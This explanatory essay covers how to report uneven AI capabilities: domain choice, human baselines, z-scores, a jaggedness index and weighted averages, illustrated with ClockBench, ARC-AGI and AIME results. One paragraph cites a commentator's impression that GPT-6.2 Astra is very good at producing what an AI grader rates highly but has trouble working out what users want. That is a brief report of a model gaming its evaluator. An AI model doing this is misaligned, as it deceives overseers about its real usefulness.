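# Reporting uneven AI progress: single aggregate scores and domain-specific baselines

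## Why one model can be ahead in one domain and behind in another

AI models improve at different speeds in different kinds of work. A model can do graduate-level science and still misread a kitchen clock, and a new version can be much better at programming than the last one but still useless at loading a washing machine. Researchers call this jaggedness, and it makes AI progress harder to report. One overall score is easy to read and compare, but it doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. Separate scores show this but don't give an overall ranking.

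A much-quoted example comes from *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Gemini Deep Think, a Google model, scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, the best model was right 50.6% of the time in March 2026, compared with 90.1% for people. (The printed chapter's highlights give 50.1%; its body and Stanford HAI's web page give 50.6%.) When models got the time wrong, their median error ranged from about one to three hours, compared with three minutes for people.

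The two results in this example come from different models. The clock score is from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High, and the chapter's ClockBench chart has no entry for Gemini Deep Think. The example therefore shows that the field as a whole is uneven, but not that any single model is. The chapter's figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro do support that stronger claim. It scored 88.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with diagrams, charts and tables, within 0.4 points of the best human experts, but 32.2% on ClockBench. Both tests use pictures, so a general weakness with images can't fully explain the gap.

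The ranking of models also changes from test to test. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. It came last of the fifteen models in the ClockBench chart, with 8.9%.

Evidence on whether later models have closed the gap in clock reading is indirect. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to draw clocks at a requested time. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a small specialist clock-reading network then judged whether both hands were within 6 degrees of the correct position. For quarter-hour times, GPT-5.6 accepted 71.8% of the clocks, Claude Opus 5 accepted 63.1%, and the specialist accepted 77.7%. For other times, the figures were 50.7%, 46.7% and 77.6%. The clocks for other times were probably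 about as accurate, and the general models probably misread more of them, but the study's human annotators read only quarter-hour clocks, so nobody checked this directly.

Models seem to do better on plain dials. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude 5.5 model read the clocks in 1,643 generated images without giving them the intended times. The two models put 96.0% of the dials in the same category in the main study and 97.3% in a replication. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, since both models can make the same mistake, and ClockBench has more unusual clock faces. Later models have probably narrowed the gap with people on ordinary clocks, but nothing yet shows that they match people on ClockBench.

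Models still trail people by a wide margin on other visual tasks. According to a Russian news report, *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), people scored 93.1% on a test of reading unstated cues in photographs and video, such as whether a car will fit through a gap. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%.

### Basic terms

Seven terms recur throughout.

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for testing AI models. ClockBench, with 180 clock designs and 720 questions, is one.
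- A domain is a kind of work or ability that a report covers separately. Mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity are common choices.
- A domain-specific baseline is the reference level against which one reads a score in that domain. On ClockBench the human 90.1% is a baseline, and it is the reason why 50.6% counts as a poor result.
- A capability profile is a model's scores listed domain by domain. A very short one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one benchmark standing in for each domain, would be 88.2% on MMMU, 77.1% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 32.2% on ClockBench.
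- An aggregate score is one number that combines results from several benchmarks or domains. The plain average of those three scores, 65.8%, is an aggregate.
- Jaggedness is the unevenness of a model's capability profile relative to that of humans. A model that beats most people at olympiad problems and loses to most people at clocks is jagged.
- Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. If five models all score between 98% and 99% on a spelling test, the test can't tell anyone which of them spells best.

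In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody is equally good at everything. They therefore define jaggedness relative to a whole population, and call a model smooth if its relative strengths and weaknesses match that population's. On this definition, a model that is worse than people by the same margin at every task is perfectly smooth, and any measurement of jaggedness depends on the choice of tasks and people.

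### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation compared with low-level perception, so machines could be superhuman at some tasks and struggle with others that seem basic. This is known as Moravec's paradox, and it still describes robots fairly well. In November 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse but had persistent trouble with grasping. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they racked five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials.

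Part of that weak performance may be due to factors outside the models. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment with physical robot arms in which the same model stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software, and in 10 of 10 with better software.

Language models are also uneven within text. Morris and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Brown and colleagues in which GPT-3, an early large language model, did well on complex language tasks from a handful of examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. The term "jagged" frontier dates from 2023, when Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied knowledge workers who used AI and applied it to the boundary between tasks the AI could do and tasks it could not. They found that this boundary did not follow how difficult people found the tasks. VentureBeat, in *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*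 (2026), credits the phrase to Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 study.

Moravec's paradox gives the rule of thumb that perception and movement will lag behind reasoning. But if the frontier has no regular relation to human difficulty, there is no such rule, and the only way to learn how a model does in a domain is to test it there.

### Why some abilities arrive earlier

People usually offer three explanations: what the training data cover, whether a computer can check the answers, and where developers invest. The quality of the evidence for them varies widely.

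The data explanation is that models do best where they have seen the most relevant examples. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* lists two ways this might apply to clocks: the training data may contain too few clock pictures, and most watches in photographs show 10:10, because sellers find the pose attractive. Cazzaniga measured the second effect in image generators. He asked 52 of them for three clocks without naming a time, and in 67% of the images all three clocks showed 10:10. When he wrote the times in digits, the 20 current models drew all three correctly in only 34% of the images. The 10:10 habit very likely comes from photographs, but Cazzaniga says his design does not identify its origin. His results also concern drawing clocks, which is a different skill from reading them.

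Two experiments suggest that more clock pictures would not be enough. In the first, summarised by Stanford HAI, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained several existing models further on 5,000 synthetic clock images. The models improved on familiar styles but failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model mixed up the hour and minute hands, it also got worse at judging where they pointed. Stanford HAI infers that the difficulty has less to do with data than with combining several visual cues in one image, though 5,000 images is a small set, and a larger and more varied one might have worked better. In the second experiment, a control, Güzelant and colleagues fine-tuned their image generator on their clocks with the time given only in words, and under 1% of the clocks it produced were right. When they gave it the angles of the hands directly, between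 63% and 78% were right, depending on the reader, so nearly all the difference came from the form in which the model received the time.

The data explanation has some support, because the specialist clock reader in the same study learned from synthetic and real clocks and reads them consistently. But the number of examples is at most part of the explanation.

The argument from checkable answers concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model's attempts at tasks are scored and it becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This is easier when a program can do the scoring, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or running tests on code. Programs can't as easily judge whether a reply did what the user had in mind. Morris and colleagues suggest, as possibilities for research, that such training may increase jaggedness because it pushes a model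 towards specific goals, and that more or different data in the earlier stages of training may reduce it.

In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems, is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, and has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This impression fits the idea that models do better where answers can be checked, but it is anecdotal, and the clock example points the other way. Clock reading is extremely easy to check, because a program can draw a clock and record the correct time with it. If checkability were sufficient, models would have mastered clocks early. It seems more likely that checkable answers give developers an opportunity to improve a model, which they may not take.

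A model may be ahead in one domain because its developers invested more in it. This explanation is plausible, but there is hardly any evidence for it. Developers have reason to spend more on programming, which customers pay for, than on reading clocks. Testing the explanation would require comparing the training effort that went into each domain with the later gains, and Stanford HAI notes that the most capable models are now among the least transparent.

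Longer reasoning before answering does not reliably fill the gaps either. An older leaderboard on ClockBench's page, *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, lists the "Instruct" version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL at 39.4% and the "Thinking" version at 14.4%. ClockBench's hypothesis is that the task requires reasoning about the image itself, where models are weaker than they are with text. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* reports a consistent result from an analysis of over 8,500 wrong answers, in which 94% came from missed visual cues and 5% from faulty logic.

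The effect of reasoning varies a lot between models. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested how well models could report which way the symbols on a chart pointed. In fast mode, GPT got 97.0% right, Claude 76.3%, Grok 64.1% and Gemini 43.0%. In thinking mode, Grok rose to 96.6% and overtook GPT, which fell to 93.3%. A capability profile therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and a report that leaves out the setting can even rank the models in the wrong order.

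### What an average leaves out

In this invented example, a report covers only two domains, each scored from 0 to 100. Over a year, one score rises while the other stays the same.

| | Start of year | End of year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 20 | 80 | +60 |
| Domain B | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 50 | +30 |

The average has risen from 20 to 50, but the model scores 80 in domain A and 20 in domain B. Someone who sees only the average will underestimate the model by 30 points for work in A. For work in B, they will overestimate it by 30 points and wrongly believe it is improving. A second model that scores 50 in both domains would have the same average, but would be better for B and worse for A.

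If the scores are success rates and a user draws half of their tasks from A and half from B, the average is still correct, and the model will succeed on 50% of them. The average becomes misleading when readers use it to answer a different question. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's mean score of 71.0 on the robot benchmark is a fair basis for ranking it against the runner-up, at 57.5, but a poor guide to how well it does a particular task, such as laundry.

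### Three questions a report may answer

Judging which model is better overall requires an aggregate score and a statement of what went into it, because "overall" always means over some mix of tasks. Models that feel very different in use can get the same aggregate score. thezvi reports that the leading models tied at 62 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index once Claude Fable 5.2 ran at a more reasonable effort setting, and complains in the same post that Astra has trouble with simple requests.

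A hospital or a software firm is more likely to ask what a model can do in its own domain than how it ranks overall. To answer that, it needs the model's score in that domain, the model setting used and a baseline. An overall ranking is a poor substitute. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, models had to find the mistakes in photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The open model Kimi K3 was about 7 months behind the frontier on this test, but only about 4.4 months behind in overall capability, according to *让 AI 学会“挑刺* from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. A firm that planned around the overall lag would expect visual skills of this kind too early.

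Planners and regulators often want to know when AI will reach a given level in a domain, such as that of a human expert. Answering this requires a series of scores over time in that domain, since even related skills can improve at different speeds. The best score on the furniture test rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026. The best score on ClockBench was 13.3% at its launch in 2025, as The Decoder reported in *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, and 50.6% by March 2026. A trend in an aggregate score could replace such a series only if the domains improved more or less together. Whether they do depends on how much a single general ability underlies all the scores, which researchers dispute.

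## Choosing the domains and a baseline for each

To find out whether domains improve together, researchers must choose the domains and what to compare each score with. Either choice can change the conclusion. According to Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro (a Google model from 2025) scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) reports that online workers solved 64.2% of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles on average, so the model did better than the average worker. But about ten workers tried each puzzle, and for 98.8% of the puzzles at least one of them found the answer, so the model did much worse than a group of that size.

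### Three ways to divide up capability

Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of list that a report could use: cognitive abilities, practical skills and deployed impacts.

Cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, are the categories that psychologists use for people. Their advantage is that the list is short and based on decades of research. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of human intelligence, has about ten to twenty top-level categories, few enough to fit in a model card (the short document in which a developer describes a model to its users). Such a list also suits readers who want to know how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as people, because some definitions of AGI are lists of cognitive abilities. One example is the ten-domain definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025.

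Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, propose ten domains. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They also say that current benchmarks leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so anyone who adopted their list today would have weak evidence for those four domains.

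Morris and colleagues see two problems with lists of cognitive abilities. Researchers who look only for human abilities may overlook useful skills that people don't have. And nobody has yet established that a model with a high score on, say, a memory test will do well at practical work that requires memory. The second problem seems more serious to me for a reader deciding whether to use a model. Burnell and colleagues accept part of it, saying that cognitive tests can't replace tests of the actual work a system will do.

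Practical skills include writing, mathematics and programming. Users and companies can easily see what a programming score means for them, and many benchmarks already test such skills. But there are too many skills to report on them all, and any shortlist is partly arbitrary. Morris and colleagues point to O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which lists 232 work activities, and to ESCO, its European counterpart, which lists about 14,000 skills. Skills also differ between cultures and change as AI changes education and jobs, so a series of scores that starts today may end up tracking skills that few people still need.

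A list based on deployed impacts follows what people use models for. Policymakers may find this list the most useful, since it is closest to economic effects. But the data appear only after people have adopted a model, so the list always lags. The economic value of a task also varies with time and place. The list probably understates weaknesses too, because people stop giving a model the tasks it fails at.

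For most reports, practical skills are probably the best starting point, because benchmarks for them exist and readers understand the categories. Cognitive abilities are better for investigating why a model fails, and usage data can help in choosing which skills to include. Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead derive ability profiles from the demands of each task.

### How many domains to have

With too few domains, strengths and weaknesses cancel out, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on MMMU and ClockBench would in a single "vision" domain. Large domains can also hide small ones. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a test with 90 items from one group of people and 10 from another. A system that gets the first 90 right and the other 10 wrong is 90% accurate overall but 0% accurate for the smaller group. The paper is about fairness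 between groups of people, but the same arithmetic applies to kinds of work.

Too many domains make a profile hard to read, as Morris and colleagues note, and also make it unreliable. Suppose a report covers all 232 O*NET activities with 20 tasks each, or 4,640 tasks in total. Even then, a model that succeeds at half of the tasks in an activity could easily have a true success rate there of anywhere between 28% and 72%. Comparing two equally good models at the usual 5% significance threshold would also produce a statistically significant difference in about 12 activities by chance alone. Each activity also needs its own baseline, which is expensive if the baseline is human performance.

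A domain is worth splitting when scores within it differ by more than chance would explain and readers would act differently if they knew about the difference. Clock reading easily meets the first condition, but only some readers would care about it.

The list of domains should be ready before the results come in. Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which can only suggest hypotheses. If someone looks through a hundred results and then creates a domain for the worst of them, the weakness may be bad luck, so they should check it on new tasks before reporting it.

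### Five possible baselines

Chance is the baseline for testing whether a model can do a task at all. On a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing gives 25% on average. The usual correction for guessing, (score − chance) / (100 − chance), turns a score of 40% into 20%. Small differences from chance mean little on a short test, since someone who guesses on 100 such questions will get 33 or more right about 4% of the time.

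When answers are open-ended, random guessing scores so low that beating it proves almost nothing. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a 15-question competition for school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have to take it about 67 times, on average, to get one question right. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design research experiments, therefore uses a more demanding minimum, which is a deliberately weak submission, written by hand, that any serious attempt should beat.

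An earlier model is the baseline for measuring progress. It requires no human participants, but the result depends heavily on how one calculates improvement. In Morris and colleagues' figures, Gemini 3 Pro improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 41% to 75% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 88% to 95% on the 2025 AIME. The visual reasoning score rose about five times as much in percentage points (34 against 7), but the mathematics score had only 12 points left to gain, and the error rate fell by about 58% on both tests. Comparing a model with its predecessor also doesn't establish whether the new one is good enough. On ClockBench, models improved quickly but were still far behind people.

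Average adults are the right baseline for testing whether a model can do what most people can. This baseline works well for clocks but badly for specialist work, where most adults score close to zero and a model can beat them without being useful to a specialist. The average can also hide big differences between people. In LeGris and colleagues' study, 33.8% of participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none.

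Experts are the relevant baseline for assessing whether a model could do professional work or cause harm that requires professional skill. Morris and colleagues give the example of comparing models with expert programmers to judge the implications for cybersecurity. But "expert" can refer to very different groups. They describe their own AIME baseline as expert, although it consists of school students who did well in an earlier competition. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive capabilities in language models, avoids this problem by reporting high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers as separate groups.

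The result also depends on whether the baseline is the average expert or the best one. *TasteVal* has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt. If every expert has an independent 60% chance of success, the better of two succeeds 84% of the time and the best of five 99% of the time. The same model could therefore be above expert level when the baseline uses two experts and below it when the baseline uses five.

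Experts with tools are the baseline for an employer who wants to know whether a model would improve on how people work now. Comparing the model with experts who have no tools would overstate its usefulness. But if the tools include AI, the baseline includes some of the AI capability that researchers are trying to measure. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build AI agents for business tasks. Two people attempted each task with access to Claude Code, a programming assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark compared their scores with those of an agent that also ran on Opus 4.8. The agent trailed the better human attempt on most tasks, which shows that a person with Opus 4.8 can often do better than Opus 4.8 alone. The comparison doesn't show how either would perform against an unaided person. The agent's score was the mean of three successful builds, so failed builds, if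 there were any, did not lower it.

*TasteVal* handles this better. Its experts and the models both had Opus 4.8 as their AI programmer, but the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, the two skills the benchmark tests.

### Collecting a human baseline

Most benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, found a human baseline in only about a third of them (146 papers had one and 305 did not). Researchers collected these baselines in very different ways. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used a crowdsourcing site and allowed AI tools, while *AwarenessBench* banned them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR used experts' results on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks.

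| Baseline | People | Time | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeGris and colleagues, evaluation puzzles | 946 online workers | No limit per puzzle | No rule reported |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* | 420 online workers with experience of testing AI | 53 minutes on average | Allowed, but not as the only source of answers |
| *AwarenessBench* | 12 in each of three groups | About five hours at most | Banned |
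| *AppSci-Bench* | Two per task | Soft limit of four hours | Claude Code allowed |
| *TasteVal* | 24 researchers, at least two per task | Same limit as the models | Allowed for programming only |
| METR's RE-Bench baseline | Experts | Eight hours | Allowed |

Burnell and colleagues recommend a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They set this minimum because many real tasks depend on knowledge people acquire through education. None of the samples in the table fits that description. The online workers in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* came from a pool the site had already screened for AI-related work, so they were probably better than average at this sort of task.

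Convenience samples are even harder to interpret. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long tasks take people, recruited participants through its authors' professional networks. Friends and colleagues of AI researchers may well be faster than most people at these tasks. The study also has 31 participation records from two data sources with no common identifier, so the number of different people is unknown.

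Small samples are too imprecise to show small differences. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 12 people could be wrong by about 13 points in either direction. Reducing that margin of error to 2 points would take nearly 400 people.

People who give up are another source of error. In the H-ARC study, 242 of the 946 participants in the evaluation part left before finishing. LeGris and colleagues recalculated the average and got 55.9% if these people would have failed every remaining puzzle, and 68.9% if they would have solved them all. They consider both extremes unrealistic, but a model that scored 60% would be above the human average under the first assumption and below it under the second.

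Incentives matter because participants who don't try hard can make a model look better by comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends strong incentives, such as money for high performance, along with enough time and suitable resources. It warns that without these the human baseline may be too low and a report may overstate the danger from a model. *AwarenessBench* paid $70 to everyone whose submission passed its quality checks, which rewarded honest work but not additional correct answers. LeGris and colleagues paid $10, plus a $1 bonus if the participant had solved one randomly chosen puzzle and described the solution adequately. Each participant had five puzzles, so solving one more raised the expected bonus by about 20 cents. They acknowledge that different pay, time pressure or recruitment could have changed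 the average.

Changing the time limit can even reverse a comparison. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites RE-Bench figures from Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index. With two hours, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Current agents would do better, but results from a single time limit still wouldn't show how the comparison changes with time. A report should use the amount of time people would have for the work in practice, or give results for several limits.

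What researchers ask people to do in that time also matters. METR told its RE-Bench experts to get the highest score they could in eight hours, but on another set of tasks, HCAST, it told people to reach a set threshold. People have no reason to continue once they reach the threshold, so those results are good evidence of how long a task takes but poor evidence of how well people could do it. *Think Fast* measures time only from the 495 correct attempts out of 733. This is reasonable, since a wrong answer can be very quick, but it leaves out slow people who gave up.

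The recommendations differ on tools. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to have the same instructions, examples, answer format and external tools. *STREAM* emphasises getting the best performance out of people, which may require tools or time that a model doesn't need. Both are reasonable. Equal conditions are better for comparing abilities, but giving people the tools and time they need is better for estimating whether a model would add anything to what experts can already do.

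AI tools further complicate human baselines because they keep improving. METR warns that access to them may have raised its human scores on RE-Bench. Participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* could use AI but were told not to rely on it exclusively. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, but it is still hard to know how many participants complied. A baseline of people using AI goes out of date when the AI does, so a report should name the AI version, as *AppSci-Bench* and *TasteVal* do.

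When a report includes a human baseline, *STREAM* asks it to state at least how much time participants had and what resources they could use. It also asks for human results in the same metrics as the model's where possible. Developers did not do all of this consistently in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from that spring with *STREAM*. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

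### Turning scores into z-scores

A mark out of 15 and a percentage of puzzles are not directly comparable. Morris and colleagues put them on one scale by counting how many human standard deviations a model is above or below the human average. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores are spread. For a task *i*, the formula is:

$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

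Here $x_i$ is the model's score, $\mu_i$ is the human mean and $\sigma_i$ is the human standard deviation. The fraction is a z-score. The rest of the formula clips it: anything above *C* becomes *C*, and anything below −*C* becomes −*C*. Morris and colleagues use *C* = 3 as an example. Without clipping, one vastly superhuman result could outweigh all the others.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 on the 2025 AIME and (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02 on ARC-AGI-1. The table lists these z-scores, those for Gemini 3 Pro, and those a perfect model would get.

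| Test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, marks out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 15 (z = 2.50) |
| ARC-AGI-1, % | 64.2 | 22.8 | 41 (z = −1.02) | 75 (z = 0.47) | 100 (z = 1.57) |

Morris and colleagues say that if human scores follow a normal distribution, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores in roughly the top 3% of the AIME baseline group and the bottom 16% of the ARC-AGI-1 baseline group.

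The jaggedness index, *J*, summarises how far apart a model's z-scores are. It is their standard deviation:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar z'\right)^2}$$

*N* is the number of tasks and $\bar z'$ is the mean of the clipped z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mean is 0.49 and both z-scores are 1.50 away from it, so *J* is 1.50. With two tasks, *J* is always half the gap between the two z-scores. For Gemini 3 Pro, the mean is 1.38 and *J* is half of 2.29 − 0.47, or 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro is better on average and less jagged, because it improved more in visual reasoning, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak.

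Morris and colleagues use this example to illustrate the method. They do not endorse these two benchmarks, and they leave measuring real models to later research. Neither Gemini model is still current.

### Problems with the z-score and the index

The two human averages come from different populations. AIME entrants have already done well in another mathematics competition, while the ARC-AGI-1 average comes from online workers. Suppose that ordinary adults averaged 1 mark on the AIME with a standard deviation of 1.5 (these numbers are invented). Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score would then be 8.1, which clipping would reduce to 3, and its jaggedness index would rise by a third, from 1.50 to 2.01, although only the comparison group had changed.

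The human baseline also depends on how many attempts people get. People in LeGris and colleagues' study averaged 64.2% with three attempts at each puzzle, 60.2% with two and 47.8% with one. Gemini 3 Pro's z-score would rise from 0.47 to 0.64 using the two-attempt average and standard deviation, and to 1.17 using the one-attempt figures. The human baseline should therefore be based on the same number of attempts as the model had.

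The standard deviation for ARC-AGI-1 has a less obvious problem. The formula requires the spread between people, but the 22.8 points appear to be the spread between puzzles, some of which are much harder than others. LeGris and colleagues compared the training and evaluation puzzles with a t-test and got a value of 7.67. Treating the two standard deviations as the spread of 400 puzzles each gives almost exactly that value, which supports this reading.

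The spread between people was larger. A third of the participants solved everything they tried and a sixth solved nothing, and those two groups alone imply a standard deviation of at least 33.4 points. With that figure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's index is 1.34 and Gemini 3 Pro's is 0.98, so jaggedness falls by 0.36 instead of 0.60. Some of the spread is luck, because each person tried at most five puzzles, so the right value may be lower than 33.4. Still, the size of the improvement in the published example depends a good deal on a number that doesn't measure the spread between people.

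A perfect model would have an index of about 0.47, not zero, which is just over half of Gemini 3 Pro's. Its z-scores would be 2.50 on the AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. They differ because the average AIME entrant is further from full marks, measured in standard deviations, than the average ARC-AGI-1 participant.

The ceilings can make an improvement look like a new weakness. A model with 100% on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7 marks on the AIME would have an index of almost zero. If its successor kept the ARC-AGI-1 score and solved every AIME problem, the index would rise to 0.47, and a reader who saw only the index would conclude that the successor was more uneven.

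The index also depends on how many tests each domain contributes. If a report included ten mathematics tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro had a z-score of 1.99, and still only one visual test, the index would fall from 1.50 to 0.86 even though the model's visual reasoning was just as weak. Giving each domain one combined z-score avoids this, but then the choice of domains determines the result.

Clipping hides all unevenness beyond the limit. A model with z-scores of 4 and 40 would get 3 on both tests, and an index of zero. Clipping has no effect in the published example, because even a perfect score gives a z-score below 3 on both tests. It would matter most for specialist tests with ordinary adults as the baseline, where a competent model could be far above 3. Morris and colleagues admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99th (a z-score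 of 2.3) or the 99.9th (3.1). This would make the limit easier to explain, but two models above it would still get the same score.

They also mention an alternative, the median absolute deviation, which does not need a clipping limit. To calculate it, one finds the median of a set of numbers, then takes the median of their distances from it. They don't work out an example, but an invented model could have z-scores of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 40 in five domains. The standard deviation is 15.7, almost entirely because of the 40. Clipping at 3 reduces it to 1.03. The median absolute deviation is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if the 40 were 1.6.

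The alternative, the median absolute deviation, solves the problem of extreme values by nearly ignoring them. This is useful for describing how uneven a model is in most domains, but readers of a safety report may be mainly interested in the one domain where a model is far ahead of people. The choice makes no difference for the two Gemini models, because with only two tasks, the median absolute deviation of the z-scores equals their standard deviation.

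Morris and colleagues also acknowledge that a single index loses the detail of the profile behind it, and that their calculation compares models and people without tools, although both use tools in practice. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may be impossible to separate. They concede that the result then depends on the harness (the software around the model), much as a person might seem more intelligent with a calculator.

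Burnell and colleagues also avoid the standard deviation by reporting the percentage of people that a system outperforms. This measure doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed, and readers can understand it. But it is limited at the top of the scale. A perfect system could not outperform people who also got full marks, and in a sample of 100 people the 99th percentile depends on one or two individuals. Burnell and colleagues recommend stating the uncertainty of every estimate. This uncertainty comes from the quality of the tasks, doubts about whether a test measures the intended ability, and variation in a model's answers when it repeats a task.

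Whichever measure a report uses, it should also give the raw scores and the measure's highest attainable value. In the Gemini example, readers could then see that 2.29 on the AIME was close to the maximum of 2.50, and that at 0.47 on ARC-AGI-1, a quarter of the puzzles were still unsolved.

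## Averaging domain scores into one number

Anyone who averages domain scores has to decide how to put the scores on a common scale, how much weight to give each domain, and how much a high score in one domain can offset a low score in another. Each decision can change which model ranks higher.

### A common scale

In an invented example, model P scores 90% in mathematics and 60% in coding, while model Q scores 70% and 75%. The plain averages are 75.0 and 72.5, so P leads. If human experts score 90% on the mathematics test and 60% on the coding test, and the report gives each model's score as a percentage of the experts' score, P gets 100 in both domains. Q gets 77.8 in mathematics and 125 in coding, which averages 101.4, so Q leads.

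If each domain score is capped at 100, Q's average falls to 88.9 and P is back in front. A cap makes sense when the question is whether a model matches people in every domain, since being better than an expert at coding doesn't help with that. But like clipping z-scores, it hides any difference between models above the limit.

### Weights

If the report keeps the raw percentages but counts coding double, P's average is (90 + 2 × 60) / 3 = 70.0 and Q's is (70 + 2 × 75) / 3 = 73.3, so Q leads. Dividing by the experts' scores had a similar effect, because it made a coding point worth 1.5 times as much as a mathematics point (90 / 60). The choice of scale therefore affects how much each domain counts, even if the report doesn't state any weights.

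The two models tie when coding has four sevenths (about 57%) of the weight. This figure is probably more useful to readers than either average, because someone whose work is 80% coding can see that Q suits them better. If one model scores at least as high as another in every domain, its average will be at least as high under any set of weights.

With equal weights, a subject's share of the total depends on how the report divides its domains. If a report covers coding and one other domain, splitting coding into writing code and fixing code raises its share from half to two thirds. For a single firm, the share of its work in each domain is a good source of weights. A report for the general public has no such source, so it should show the results under several sets of weights. It should also keep those weights fixed over time, since changing them between versions can give the same model a different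 score. Some indexes fit the scores statistically instead of setting weights by hand.

### How far strengths may offset weaknesses

The generalised mean turns the third decision into a single number, *p*. For *n* domains with scores $s_i$ and weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the formula is:

$$M_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p} \quad (p \neq 0), \qquad M_0 = \prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,w_i}$$

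This is the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1, the geometric mean when *p* = 0, and the harmonic mean when *p* = −1. The lower *p* is, the more the weak domains count. The result approaches the lowest score as *p* falls towards minus infinity, and the highest as *p* rises towards infinity.

Suppose a model scores 80, 50 and 20 in three equally weighted domains. The arithmetic mean is 50.0. The geometric mean is 43.1, the cube root of the product of the scores (80,000). The harmonic mean is 36.4, the reciprocal of the average of 1/80, 1/50 and 1/20 (0.0275). The table also shows how the means change when the model gains 15 points in its strongest or its weakest domain.

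| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 50, 20 | 50.0 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| 95, 50, 20 (strongest improved) | 55.0 | 45.6 | 37.3 |
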